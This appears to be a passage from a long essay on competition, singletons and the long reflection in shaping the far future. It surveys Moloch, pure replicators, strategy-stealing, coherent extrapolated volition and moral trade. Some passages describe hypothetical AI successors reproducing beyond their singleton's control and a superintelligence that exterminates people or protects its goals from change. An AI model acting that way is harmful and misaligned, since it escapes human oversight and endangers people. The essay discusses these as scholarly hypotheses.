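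We can't easily tell whether such workers would suffer. Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, warns against judging this by imagining ourselves in their place. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their loved ones, but competition might produce workers who feel differently.

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) names the general pattern after an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children. In this pattern, also called a multipolar trap, people compete for one thing, and each can gain an edge by giving up something else they value. Once some do it, the rest must follow or fail, and everyone ends up in the same relative position as before, but without the thing they gave up.

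One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody makes any money. If everyone runs a filter that costs $300 a month, each earns $700. But a farmer who then switches off the filter earns $999, while the others earn $699.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that niceness can win if people are, say, 95% selfish instead of 100%. In the lake example, this is too little altruism to keep a farmer running a filter voluntarily. Switching it off gains the farmer $299 and costs the others $999 in total. A farmer who weights their own profit at 0.95 and everyone else's at 0.05 would count that as a gain of 284 against a loss of 50, and the weight on others would have to reach 0.23 before they left the filter on. But the same farmer would pay a great deal for a rule that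 bound everybody, because raising the other 999 farms' profits from nothing to $700 a month each is worth as much to this farmer as about $36,800 a month of their own. Mild altruism may therefore be enough to establish rules, provided people act before the least scrupulous have driven everyone else out of business.

### The model of pure replicators

QRI's version of the worry concerns which minds an intelligence will choose to build or run. Gómez-Emilsson writes e(o|i,s,c) for the efficiency with which a system s, such as a brain or a computer, turns an input i into an output o under physical constraints c, such as temperature and available energy. The system's valence is v(s|i), as before, and any theory of consciousness may supply it. If P(i) is the probability of each input, the intelligence picks the system with the highest expected utility:

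Σ P(i) · U(e(o|i,s,c), v(s|i)), summing over all inputs.

An altruistic intelligence has a utility function U that rises with v. A pure replicator's U ignores v.

Suppose 90% of inputs are routine and 10% are emergencies. A calm mind has an efficiency of 10 on routine work and 8 in emergencies, and its valence is always 2. A fearful mind is identical on routine work, but in an emergency its efficiency rises to 20 and its valence falls to −30. On average, the calm mind has an efficiency of 9.8 and a valence of 2, while the fearful mind has an efficiency of 11 and a valence of −1.2. An altruist who adds the two numbers scores the calm mind at 11.8 and the fearful one at 9.8, and chooses the calm one. A pure replicator chooses the fearful mind and gets 12% more work from the same resources.

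If both use their output to make copies of themselves, the pure replicator's descendants gradually take over. Gómez-Emilsson concludes that evolution pushes intelligences to stop caring how the systems they use feel. An environment could reward altruism, for instance through laws, but a neighbouring environment without the reward might produce more efficient inhabitants, who could then invade and abolish the reward. He therefore looks for environments where the reward is so basic that no stable environment could lack it.

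The argument holds only if efficiency and good feeling conflict. In the best case Gómez-Emilsson considers, only differences among positive states are useful for computation. The most ruthless replicators would then fill their machines with bliss because it worked best, which he says would almost make him believe in a benevolent God. In the worst case, only negative states are useful, and every future being is either unconscious or in torment. He suggests that people in such a universe should conspire to stop evolution. A fully optimised mind might also need no consciousness.

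He thinks it most likely that pleasure and pain are each useful for some tasks. If people knew which tasks, they would know what sort of economy to promote, but anyone who wanted to exploit suffering could use the same knowledge. If several stable ecosystems are possible, early choices could determine which one comes about.

His remedies draw on conditions in 2017, when much of the economy sold pleasant experiences, many people were altruistic, and happy people tended to be more motivated and productive. He called for a "Manhattan Project of Consciousness", a large research effort to find a lasting state of mind that combines happiness, drive and kindness. One of his models for this state was the drug MDMA, which makes people feel happy and sociable.

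In the earlier essay on happy minds, Gómez-Emilsson also proposed "Super-Shulgin Academies", groups of researchers who would explore states of consciousness and sell what they found. The academies would admit only benevolent members and study how to defend themselves against replicators. Once rich enough, they might publish a free library of every known state, so that people could gain power only by discovering something new.

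He judges this plan by three conditions for a lasting strategy: it must do well against other strong strategies, do well against itself, and resist opponents designed to exploit it. Cooperating explorers could meet the second condition, and expertise about minds might help with the third. But the explorers can earn a living only if the surrounding society values their discoveries, and he admits that a society of pure replicators wouldn't. The market could delay a takeover while people who enjoy life still have money to spend, but the academies' income would shrink if those people's share of the economy did.

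### Postponing the good

In the model, caring about valence also puts an altruist at a continual disadvantage. Shulman replies that an altruist could postpone almost all of that disadvantage. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

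The Eudaimonians' probes would need extra instructions, but Shulman estimates that these might add only one part in a billion to the enormous amount of data a probe already carries to navigate between galaxies and build factories. Since data is a small part of a probe's mass, the extra instructions might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a negligible gap compared with the effects of dust and uneven distances between stars.

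If accessible space were unlimited, even this handicap would eventually let the Locusts surround their neighbours. The expansion of space prevents that by limiting how far anyone can go. Copying errors need not ruin the plan either, because computers can compare stored copies and correct mistakes far more reliably than living cells can. Launching directly from the home system, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, also helps, because only a few generations of copying separate the original designers from a distant settlement, which leaves little variation for selection to act on.

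One critic objected that the strategy takes great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with enough of it. Another critic worried that the probes themselves might suffer. Shulman replied that they would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for minds, so the lives created later would make up most of the total.

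The AI researcher Paul Christiano called the general idea behind Shulman's reply the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals and differ only in how they finally use their resources. The name comes from game theory. In a game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then adopt that strategy.

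A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the handicap. Suppose two lineages each start with one star, and the faster one grows by a factor G = 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, enough to fill 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each. If the slower lineage grows at a fraction r of that rate, its final share of the total is

1 / (1 + G<sup>1−r</sup>).

| Growth rate relative to the rival | Final share of the total | Head start needed to finish level |
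|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 49% | 1.05 times the rival's resources |
| 99% | 38% | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 8% | 12 times |
| 90% | 0.7% | 135 times |

A lineage that gives up 1% of its growth rate therefore keeps a large part of the universe, while one that gives up 10% loses nearly everything. With Shulman's handicap of one part in a trillion, a lineage would end up with almost exactly as much as its rival.

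These figures assume that both lineages double steadily about 71 times. That may be realistic for factories multiplying around one star, but ships can't keep doubling the distance they travel each year. If each side expands into its own region of space, a civilisation moving at 90% of its rival's speed fills 73% as much volume and ends with 42% of the total. The calculation also leaves out war, trade, theft and changes of mind. War matters most, because a civilisation that settles half the galaxies and then disarms might not keep them.

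### When good agents cannot copy the winners

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined these limits in a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He expects biological humans to become uncompetitive at almost all work once AI is advanced enough, but he doesn't think this means human values must lose. Highly competitive AI systems might work on behalf of people who could never do the work themselves, much as a hired guard protects a child because the parent wants the child safe. Good values might be handicapped if engineers find it hard to make AI pursue them, but Carlsmith mainly discusses the handicaps that would remain even if the engineers succeeded.

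Carlsmith complains that writers on Moloch often confuse two problems. One is the negative-sum contest, in which all sides end up worse off than under some available agreement. For example, two civilisations might burn whole star systems to get ahead of each other, although both would prefer to go slower and keep the fuel. Since everyone wants to escape such a contest, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology for making binding promises will let them do so.

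Agreement doesn't help when good agents are at a disadvantage against a rival that likes competing. A machine that wants to turn the universe into paperclips still needs resources at the end, so it has a reason to accept a truce. An agent with what Carlsmith calls locust-like values, such as QRI's pure replicator, wants to consume resources and grow for no further purpose. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and it has no wish to stop. Good agents may fall behind unless they do the same, but doing so would destroy the resources they hoped to use.

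Shulman had partly anticipated this. His Eudaimonians also burn resources early in the race whenever the extra speed gains them more resources than it uses, and stop when few unclaimed galaxies remain. The remaining dispute is how much the Locusts gain by burning beyond that point. Physics limits the gain for travel, because a probe needs about three and a half times as much energy to reach 99.9% of the speed of light as to reach 99%. But no comparable limit is known for weapons. If attackers have the advantage in space, good agents must keep up with rivals who enjoy building arsenals for their own sake.

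One reader of the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage, and guessed that ignoring the Locusts altogether would reduce the future's value by about 20%. Carlsmith is wary of how confidently people make such predictions. Nobody has experienced war between star systems, so such estimates are little more than guesses.

He also lists handicaps that could arise against less exotic rivals:

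- Good agents may refuse to lie, steal or break promises.
- The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which good agents count as a cost and their rivals don't.
- Good agents may have to protect fragile biological humans, whom an enemy can threaten.
- Rivals may not mind if their successors' values change, and so save the expense of preventing it.
- Some bad values may be easier to spread by persuasion than good ones.
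- Agents who don't stop to reflect may act sooner, even if they would regret the result.

Another reader applied the last point to space settlement, where a race to launch the first probes would disadvantage anyone who stopped to think about ethics first. This is a problem for the proposal to study the nature of value for a long time before making irreversible choices. Waiting loses very little in an empty universe, but it could lose almost everything if one group refuses to wait.

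In the discussion after the talk, Carlsmith admitted that his argument is slightly unfair, since he can pick whichever rival would do best against good values, and a real contest might not include that rival. Bad agents can also have scruples, dependants and weaknesses. He still worries that competition rewards agents who begin to value power for itself, so ordinary agents could gradually become more like locusts without anyone designing them that way.

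His answer is to stop the most dangerous competitors from arising, or from growing strong enough to matter. That could mean banning certain kinds of mind and limiting reproduction, settlement, technological progress or military power. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they could not overthrow him. People who ask for wise control may get incompetent or totalitarian control, or a stagnant culture that crushes newcomers as guilds and monopolies do. Control may not be feasible, because whoever is in control would have to foresee conflicts inside the system as well as outside it, and keep values from drifting without forbidding people to learn.

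How much of this danger to accept depends on how bad a world of locusts would be. Carlsmith thinks such a world may be better than people assume. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if any sufficiently intelligent, self-reflective agent is conscious, a great deal of consciousness would survive. The world might also be varied, with constantly changing strategies. He is less hopeful that it would contain pleasure, or kindness towards anyone too weak to repay it. He concludes that unlimited competition has a serious chance of being terrible, and that the best futures would require restraining it a good deal, at least for locust-like values.

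### Whether competition can produce good values

In a keynote in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge challenged the assumption that intense competition destroys everything except fitness. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet they have evolved into a huge variety of forms instead of converging on one. Every organism has limited energy, so getting better at one thing makes it worse at another. Each new species also creates opportunities for others to live on or around it.

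The more common a type becomes, the more its competitors gain from specialising against it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Suppose a type multiplies by 1.2 − 0.4p each generation, where p is its share of the population, and all the others multiply by 1. The type spreads while it is rare, but its advantage shrinks as it grows and disappears when it reaches half the population.

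Millidge extends the argument from variety to values. People who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone, so competition favours friendship, and also anger, which makes people punish cheats. Millidge sees liberalism and democracy as later inventions that also help people cooperate, even in large groups with different beliefs. A society of competing AIs might reinvent many of these values and institutions.

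Game theory shows how agents can have a reason to cooperate when they are likely to meet again. Suppose two agents each earn 3 points in any round where both cooperate and 1 where both cheat, while an agent that cheats when the other cooperates earns 5. If each responds to cheating by never cooperating again, and the chance of another round is δ, an agent can expect a total of 3/(1 − δ) points from cooperating and 5 + δ/(1 − δ) from cheating. Cooperating earns more whenever δ is above one half. Long-lived AIs with good memories could therefore have even more reason to cooperate than humans do.

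But if the victim can't retaliate, the cheat collects 5 points every round and has no selfish reason to stop, however long the game lasts. Millidge accepts that recognisable values depend on conditions such as the ability to retaliate. Agents also need roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, ways to communicate, and memories of who cheated. And they must be unable to calculate every consequence, because rules such as "do not steal" are shortcuts for minds that can't work out each case. AIs might read one another's minds, merge, or calculate the best moment to betray an ally, and any of these could make human-like values unnecessary.

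Critics of the talk distinguished useful cooperation from caring about someone. An agent that cooperates only because it benefits will abandon its partner when the benefit ends, whereas a friend values the other person for their own sake. A corporation can have a reputation and keep its agreements, but a world containing only corporations would have nobody in it to benefit. One critic pointed to how humans have treated other animals, which have little power to bargain. Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and that AI cooperation might exclude humans or lack anything we would call a value. This leaves the narrower claim that competition can produce good values, and did so in human evolution.

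Pearce expects selection to favour happiness for a different reason. In a passage that Gómez-Emilsson quotes, he predicts that parents will choose their children's genes and that few will want a depressed child, so each generation will be happier than the last. But in his manifesto on HedWeb, he argues that natural selection made suffering worse over time, because anguish helped genes to spread even as it harmed the animals that carried them. His optimism therefore depends on loving parents replacing blind selection. That could well happen in human families, but an employer who copies a software worker a million times has no such motive, and the copies could easily outnumber those families.

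In *The Goodness of the Universe*, the futurist John Smart (2021) claims that networks of minds become more ethical and empathic as they grow more complex. He cites histories of declining violence and expects machine intelligence to be more self-restrained than biological life. Commenters on the essay questioned the evidence on violence and noted that western civilisation took more than a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome. Smart conceded that progress had been bumpier than some histories suggest, and he acknowledges in the essay that little science exists to prove or disprove his belief.

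Smart's theory also has the problem that the least wise civilisations could end up with most of the universe, even if most civilisations became wiser with age. Smart thinks advanced civilisations turn inwards, towards ever smaller and denser technology, instead of spreading through space. If 99 out of 100 did so, the one exception could still settle the empty galaxies.

### A singleton as the remedy

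If competition won't protect good values, the obvious alternative is to end it. Bostrom argued in 2004 that, under certain conditions, only global coordination to control evolution could prevent the outcomes he described. Gómez-Emilsson expects pure replicators to win by default unless people create a singleton early, although he wrote in 2016 that he wanted to delay one for as long as possible. Alexander hoped for a "Gardener", a power strong enough to protect human values everywhere.

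A singleton could tax whatever gave ruthless agents their advantage instead of abolishing all competition. In the calculation above, reducing the faster lineage's growth rate by 1% would be enough to stop it outgrowing a lineage with a 1% handicap.

Such a policy could survive some evasion. Suppose the singleton slows everybody's growth by 10%, and a group with a billionth of all resources escapes and grows at the full rate. By the time it has grown by a factor of 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, its share has risen 135-fold, to about one part in seven million. A ban on settlement could tolerate much less evasion. If everyone else stays at home to reflect, a single escaped probe that copies itself could claim most of the reachable stars before anyone caught up. A singleton that wanted a long pause would therefore need far more surveillance than one that only slowed growth.

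Distance makes any kind of control harder. Millidge points out that a mind spread around a star would take minutes to have a thought involving all of it, and one spanning two neighbouring stars would take years. A singleton would have to govern remote galaxies through successors it trusted but couldn't supervise. Some of them might start reproducing for their own benefit, which Millidge compares to cancer. Correcting errors in stored values would help, but it wouldn't stop successors from interpreting the same values differently in new circumstances.

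Alexander doubted that a society which restrained itself through authoritarian rule could compete with unrestrained foreign civilisations. Carlsmith accepts that a restrained humanity would probably lose to fully developed power-maximising aliens, but thinks the simplest explanation for why we see no aliens is that life is extremely rare. A singleton could keep its defences strong while restraining competition at home, but it would then maintain the kind of power that makes singletons dangerous.

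The gravest risk is that the singleton has bad values. A singleton would also remove the rough equality of power that, according to Millidge, gave people a reason to treat one another well. Suppose that value is linear in resources, that a good singleton would achieve a value of 1, and that competition would leave 38% of resources with agents who have good values and waste the rest. If a bad singleton would be worth 0, creating a singleton has a higher expected value than competition only if its chance of being good is above 38%. If a bad singleton would fill the universe with enough suffering to be worth −0.5, the chance must be above 59%. But if good values are such a disadvantage that competition would leave agents who hold them with only 0.7% of resources, the required chances fall to 0.7% and 34% respectively.

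The case for a singleton is therefore strongest if good values put their holders at a large disadvantage that nobody can postpone, and Shulman's argument gives some reason to doubt that they do. If the disadvantage is small, a narrower agreement looks better. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every kind of value except the locust-like ones, and Carlsmith agreed that this would help if few other values had a dangerous advantage. Enforcing even that rule would require inspectors who could recognise an agent only halfway to becoming a locust, and a power that could stop it.

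## Settling who decides, and when

A power that restrained competition would have to enforce somebody's idea of a good future, but people disagree about what a good future is, and they may all be wrong. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery. Anyone who wrote down the goals for a galaxy today would probably make similar errors.

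Several writers therefore favour specifying a procedure for finding out what is good, instead of specifying what is good. Bostrom calls this indirect normativity in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Some proposals give the task to a machine that predicts what people would conclude, some to a machine that looks for moral truth, and others to people themselves over a very long time. Groups that never agree could also bargain.

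### Predicting what humanity would want

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition starts from the gap between what people choose and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for A and his volition is for B. A machine following the proposal would model each person's mind and then extend the model in four ways:

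1. It adds the facts that the person lacks.
2. It lets the model think faster and more cleverly.
3. It changes the model as the person would like to change. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but wishes he hated nobody, the killing is not part of his volition.
4. It lets the models influence one another, because people's values develop in company.

The machine then acts only where the results agree. It gives less weight to a result that is unpredictable, contradicts itself, or would be very hard to explain to the person today. A clear, strong preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a muddled one held by 60%. The machine needs less agreement to heed a warning than to follow an instruction. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably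 stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the results are too chaotic to use, it shuts down safely.

Within two days of writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided that they should not bind the first version of the machine. That version would mainly work out what procedure people would rather have and replace itself with that procedure. This is why he would extrapolate humanity as a whole instead of granting each person a separate wish. A collective procedure could still hand everything over to individuals. If the machine started with separate wishes, individuals could never rewrite the rules for how those wishes interact, so any mistake in the rules would be permanent.

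The main objection is that reflection may have no definite result. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* points out that everything people learn affects how they understand what they learn next, so someone who reads world history before philosophy might end up with different values from someone who reads them in the other order. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* predicts the opposite, that extrapolating one particular person's values would give the same answer as extrapolating everybody's, because that person would probably choose to take everyone else into account and the universe is so rich in resources that selfish desires would soon be satisfied.

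Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't need that much optimism, because the machine leaves options open wherever volitions diverge. But the machine might then have little to do on a cosmic scale. People's volitions could converge on the view that nobody should fill a galaxy with torture, yet diverge completely on what to fill it with.

It is also unclear who could check the result. Yudkowsky considered a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he thinks any good future would contain something that would horrify people today, just as interracial marriage would have disgusted most abolitionists in 1800. A judge who rejected everything shocking would preserve today's errors.

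### Asking a machine for the moral truth

Bostrom also discusses a design he calls moral rightness, in which a superintelligence works out what is objectively right and does it. If it finds that there are no objective moral facts, it could shut down or carry out some harmless default action. The design is dangerous because it doesn't depend on what people would want. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the machine might turn the reachable universe into hedonium and kill everyone, because human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

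*Superintelligence odds and ends II*, by the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014), describes an even worse case. In it, every conscious life contains more suffering than pleasure, and evolution has deluded us about how happy we are. The best possible total would then be zero, so the machine would try to exterminate all sentient beings.

MacAskill is sympathetic to moral realism, but he thinks it would be reckless to tell AI systems to find out what is right and do it. He would rather have them produce arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people make the judgements. If people did hand decisions over to machines, they could do so gradually over a very long time.

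### Taking a long time to think

Ord and MacAskill call the period in which people would do this the long reflection. In Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), humanity first reaches existential security, meaning that the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It then works out what it really wants, and only afterwards tries to achieve it. Ord suggests taking centuries or more. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and compares this to someone spending a few minutes choosing a career. At Ord's estimated rate of loss, a delay of 10,000 years would put about two millionths of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

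The economist Robin Hanson attacked the idea in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He argues that over a few decades, many small choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war. People would grow used to a static society and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and the reflection might go on forever.

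In the discussion thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one reader replied that society would need to ban only changes that are irreversible even in principle. Another answered that almost nothing short of extinction is irreversible if people devote enough resources to undoing it. Supporters of a long reflection therefore need to name the acts they would forbid. Banning a few acts, such as launching self-copying probes, would take much less control than stopping all lasting change, but it would still take enough surveillance to catch a single launch.

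Some bans would also be very hard to maintain. One participant in the thread could not imagine a society that funded Alzheimer's research but outlawed living past 120 for thousands of years while it deliberated. Others noted that most of human history was nearly static, and that the likely alternatives to a long reflection might be worse.

A more serious difficulty is that the reflection is supposed to start after humanity has dealt with the main dangers, so it can't guide earlier choices about AI. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, makes a similar point for people who care most about preventing suffering. He thinks careful altruists will avoid most terrible outcomes if they end up in control, and he expects most suffering to come from futures that pass a point of no return before such people have any control.

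Wei Dai argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that people lack more than time. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, and are easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. Dai also sees much of human morality as a contest for status. Dai hopes that people have somehow made progress on these problems over a very long period, and may continue to if nobody gains the power to stop them.

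Ord replied that he sees this correction as part of the long reflection. He prefers the messy process of philosophy, politics and civil society that has already improved morality, and warns that a more formal process might get stuck. Dai still disagrees with putting existential security first, as Ord's book does. Dai thinks nobody can be secure until people have corrected most of these flaws, because a flawed humanity might end the reflection too early or lock in a wrong answer.

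### Whether people would aim at the good

All this thinking is useful only if people act on the results. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to promote it. These people would have to want to promote the good itself, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who would keep helping the poor even after learning that something else was better cares about the poor, but not about the good in this sense. If such convergence were likely, even a global dictator might produce a mostly-great future, and many readers of the essay's early drafts believed this.

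MacAskill and Moorhouse are doubtful. People today seem to share many values, but some of that agreement results from pressure. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People also want health and wealth for very different ultimate purposes, and those differences would matter more once everyone had plenty of both.

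The history of moral progress is also only weak evidence. People naturally think that values have improved when they have moved towards their own. Under total utilitarianism, for example, the shift to smaller families may have been a great loss, since the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four. In addition, much of the progress came from groups who protested on their own behalf. Chickens and people who will never exist can't do that, and designers could build digital minds that never complain.

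Superintelligent advisers would make reflection much easier, but people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do now. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought might have no effect on them today. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare presenting such an argument now to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

Great wealth is a better reason for hope, because selfish desires tend to run out. Suppose people's benefit from spending on themselves grows with the logarithm of the amount, while each dollar they give away is worth the same small amount to them. If they start giving only after spending $1 billion on themselves, they will give away 99.9% of a trillion dollars. But some selfish desires, such as wanting to own as many galaxies as possible, have no such limit. Billionaires today give away about $50 billion a year, while their wealth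 of about $16 trillion would earn around $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%.

Patient people might also come to own most resources, because they save more. But patient people can have a mistaken ideology, and the important decisions may come before they have accumulated those resources.

Even people who reflect sincerely may reach different conclusions. Two classical utilitarians could disagree about which physical structures produce happiness most efficiently and which experiences are best. If few uses of matter are nearly as good as the best one, each might regard the other's ideal universe as mostly wasted.

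Self-interest might lead to the good even if nobody aimed at it, as it has often led to material wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could happen if having a good experience makes people believe it is good. But the best experiences may be so alien that humans couldn't have them and remain themselves. People also have no selfish reason to create extra happy lives that don't benefit them, and may have one to create miserable servants.

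### Whether advanced minds would find the good themselves

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom defends in *Superintelligence*, holds that almost any values are compatible with any level of intelligence. If it is true, a superintelligence could understand ethics perfectly and still want only to make paperclips. Bostrom also expects advanced minds to protect their final goals from change. Haggstrom finds both claims plausible but notes that nobody has proved either. An unknown principle of nature might lead every sufficiently intelligent being to discover morality and act on it, though he guesses that there isn't one.

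The AI researcher David Dalrymple took the realist side of this dispute in 2026. Participants in a dialogue from the same year debated whether good is a natural abstraction, meaning a concept that very different minds would all form because it matches a real pattern in the world, as the concept of a tree may. But having a concept doesn't give a mind any reason to care about it. A good swindler, for example, understands honesty very well. If good is a natural abstraction, it would be easier to tell a machine what we want, but machines would pursue the good unprompted only if understanding it also motivated them.

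MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three possibilities: hardly any minds with different preferences would converge, humans would converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens, or a large share of all three groups would converge. Forethought's essay treats the second as the least likely, though many people believe it. Human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target, so if humans do converge, something about the world is probably leading them there, and it could lead AIs there too.

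This affects how much anyone should fear being replaced. The writer Daniel Faggella argues that humanity should aim to create a worthy successor, an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse contrasts this with a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might seem empty of what we care about even if nothing in it offended us. Both sides want to prevent an AI catastrophe, and he thinks they might be able to trade. Faggella's proposal requires humans to recognise a worthy successor before handing over control. That would be difficult, because if the orthogonality thesis is true, an unworthy one could be just as intelligent and give equally convincing answers about ethics.

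### Dividing the universe

People can trade even if they never agree on what matters. Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob recycles, Annie stops littering, and each thinks the world has improved. Ord calls this moral trade. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued early on that groups with different values could all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

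Bostrom, for example, would let a superintelligence turn the universe into hedonium except for a preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. Suppose that one group has a linear view and another has a human-centred bounded view. On the bounded view, w star systems of good lives have a value of w/(w + 1), so the first system is worth half the maximum. If the group with the bounded view gets the Milky Way, with its 100 billion stars, it falls short of its maximum by only one part in 100 billion. The group with the linear view gets the other galaxies and loses one part in 20 billion. If they had fought instead, with equal chances of winning everything, each could have expected only about half its maximum.

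The second group could be a large majority and still have little reason to keep the distant galaxies. *Stratified Utopia* proposes a general arrangement in which ordinary values get the resources near Earth and exotic values get the distant ones.

Haggstrom objects that a small fraction can be an enormous amount. Keeping the preserve might mean that 10<sup>24</sup> beings thrive in the Milky Way instead of 10<sup>45</sup> even happier ones. He compares pointing to the hedonium elsewhere to excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive. The objection is strong if a committed utilitarian already controls everything and gives up the galaxy for nothing, but much weaker if giving it up secures an agreement. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies, the deal is worthwhile when it raises the chance of getting the remaining ones by more than about one in 20 billion.

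People can trade galaxies only if they own them, and nobody does yet. MacAskill once suggested giving each of ten billion people an equal share, about two reachable galaxies each, and letting them trade. This seems fairer than letting the first settlers keep what they reach, but it has problems too. Later generations would start with nothing if only people alive on a certain date received shares, but if every new mind received one, anybody who could copy a digital mind could claim more of the universe. MacAskill also doubted whether anyone could enforce the division, and worried that if there is a correct moral view, many owners might miss it.

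### When bargaining fails

Two sides with linear views have much less to offer each other. If each owns half of everything and uses it separately, each gets half of what it wants. They can both do better only with a hybrid that serves both views. For example, hedonists and people who value wisdom might create a society that is both blissful and wise. If each side considered that society 80% as good as its own favourite use of the resources, each would get 80% of what it wants instead of half. But the hybrid benefits both sides only if each considers it more than half as good as its favourite use. If only a few very specific arrangements of matter come close to the best, such a hybrid probably doesn't exist.

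If the correct view is linear, its success therefore depends on how much its supporters own before trading. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about 10/N of the people with linear preferences of any kind. If N is 1,000, that share is 1%, and without good hybrids altruists could achieve only about 1% of the possible value.

Threats can do even more damage. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't care, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out such threats, and each unit of those resources does a hundred times as much harm as its best use would do good. The harm cancels everything achieved with the other 99%. MacAskill and Moorhouse combine these points with the distinction between adding up goods and bads together and adding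 them up separately.

| The correct view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody can make such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, joint, bads not much heavier than goods | Mostly-great future likely | Likely |
| Bounded, joint, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, separate | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, bads not much heavier | Uncertain | Unlikely without good hybrids |
| Linear, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Unlikely without good hybrids |

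Preventing threats would thus help on most views, even if it required large sacrifices. But MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system capable of preventing them, and they admit that they haven't studied threats closely. Writers rarely discuss threats in public because doing so could spread ideas that make threats more common.

The timing of a bargain matters too. Today, many people might gladly give up any claim on distant galaxies in return for better health or a bigger house. Once they are rich enough to have those things, more galaxies may be all that is left to offer them. An early bargain would therefore satisfy more people with fewer resources, but it would come before the long reflection, so people might trade away something they would later value more than anything else.

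These arguments led MacAskill to change his estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put its expected value below 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after first encountering some of the arguments, and now puts it between 5% and 10%.

### Aiming for a good intermediate state

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) gives MacAskill's case for aiming at viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future, instead of at a fixed ideal. This can make sense even if we don't know what the ideal is, just as it can make sense for lost hikers to climb to higher ground before they know where they should end up. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia might look like.

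MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopianism means choosing an ideal society and aiming for it, but past utopias look terrible to later generations, and he expects ours would too. Protopianism means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects during the transition to superintelligence. For example, it doesn't help us decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

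The philosopher John Rawls called things that people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought, "primary goods". MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid wars and benefit from trade. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, MacAskill compared the task to the US Constitutional Convention, which in his view locked in a process for deliberating and experimenting instead of a particular outcome.

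The proposal fits what people know now better than any fixed utopia does, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. MacAskill defines viatopia by where it leads, so nobody can be sure that a society qualifies without some idea of which futures are good. Several items on the list would help a society with bad aims just as much. He also wants viatopian structures to be hard to overturn, which would make any flaws in them hard to correct.

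### By what right anyone would decide for everyone

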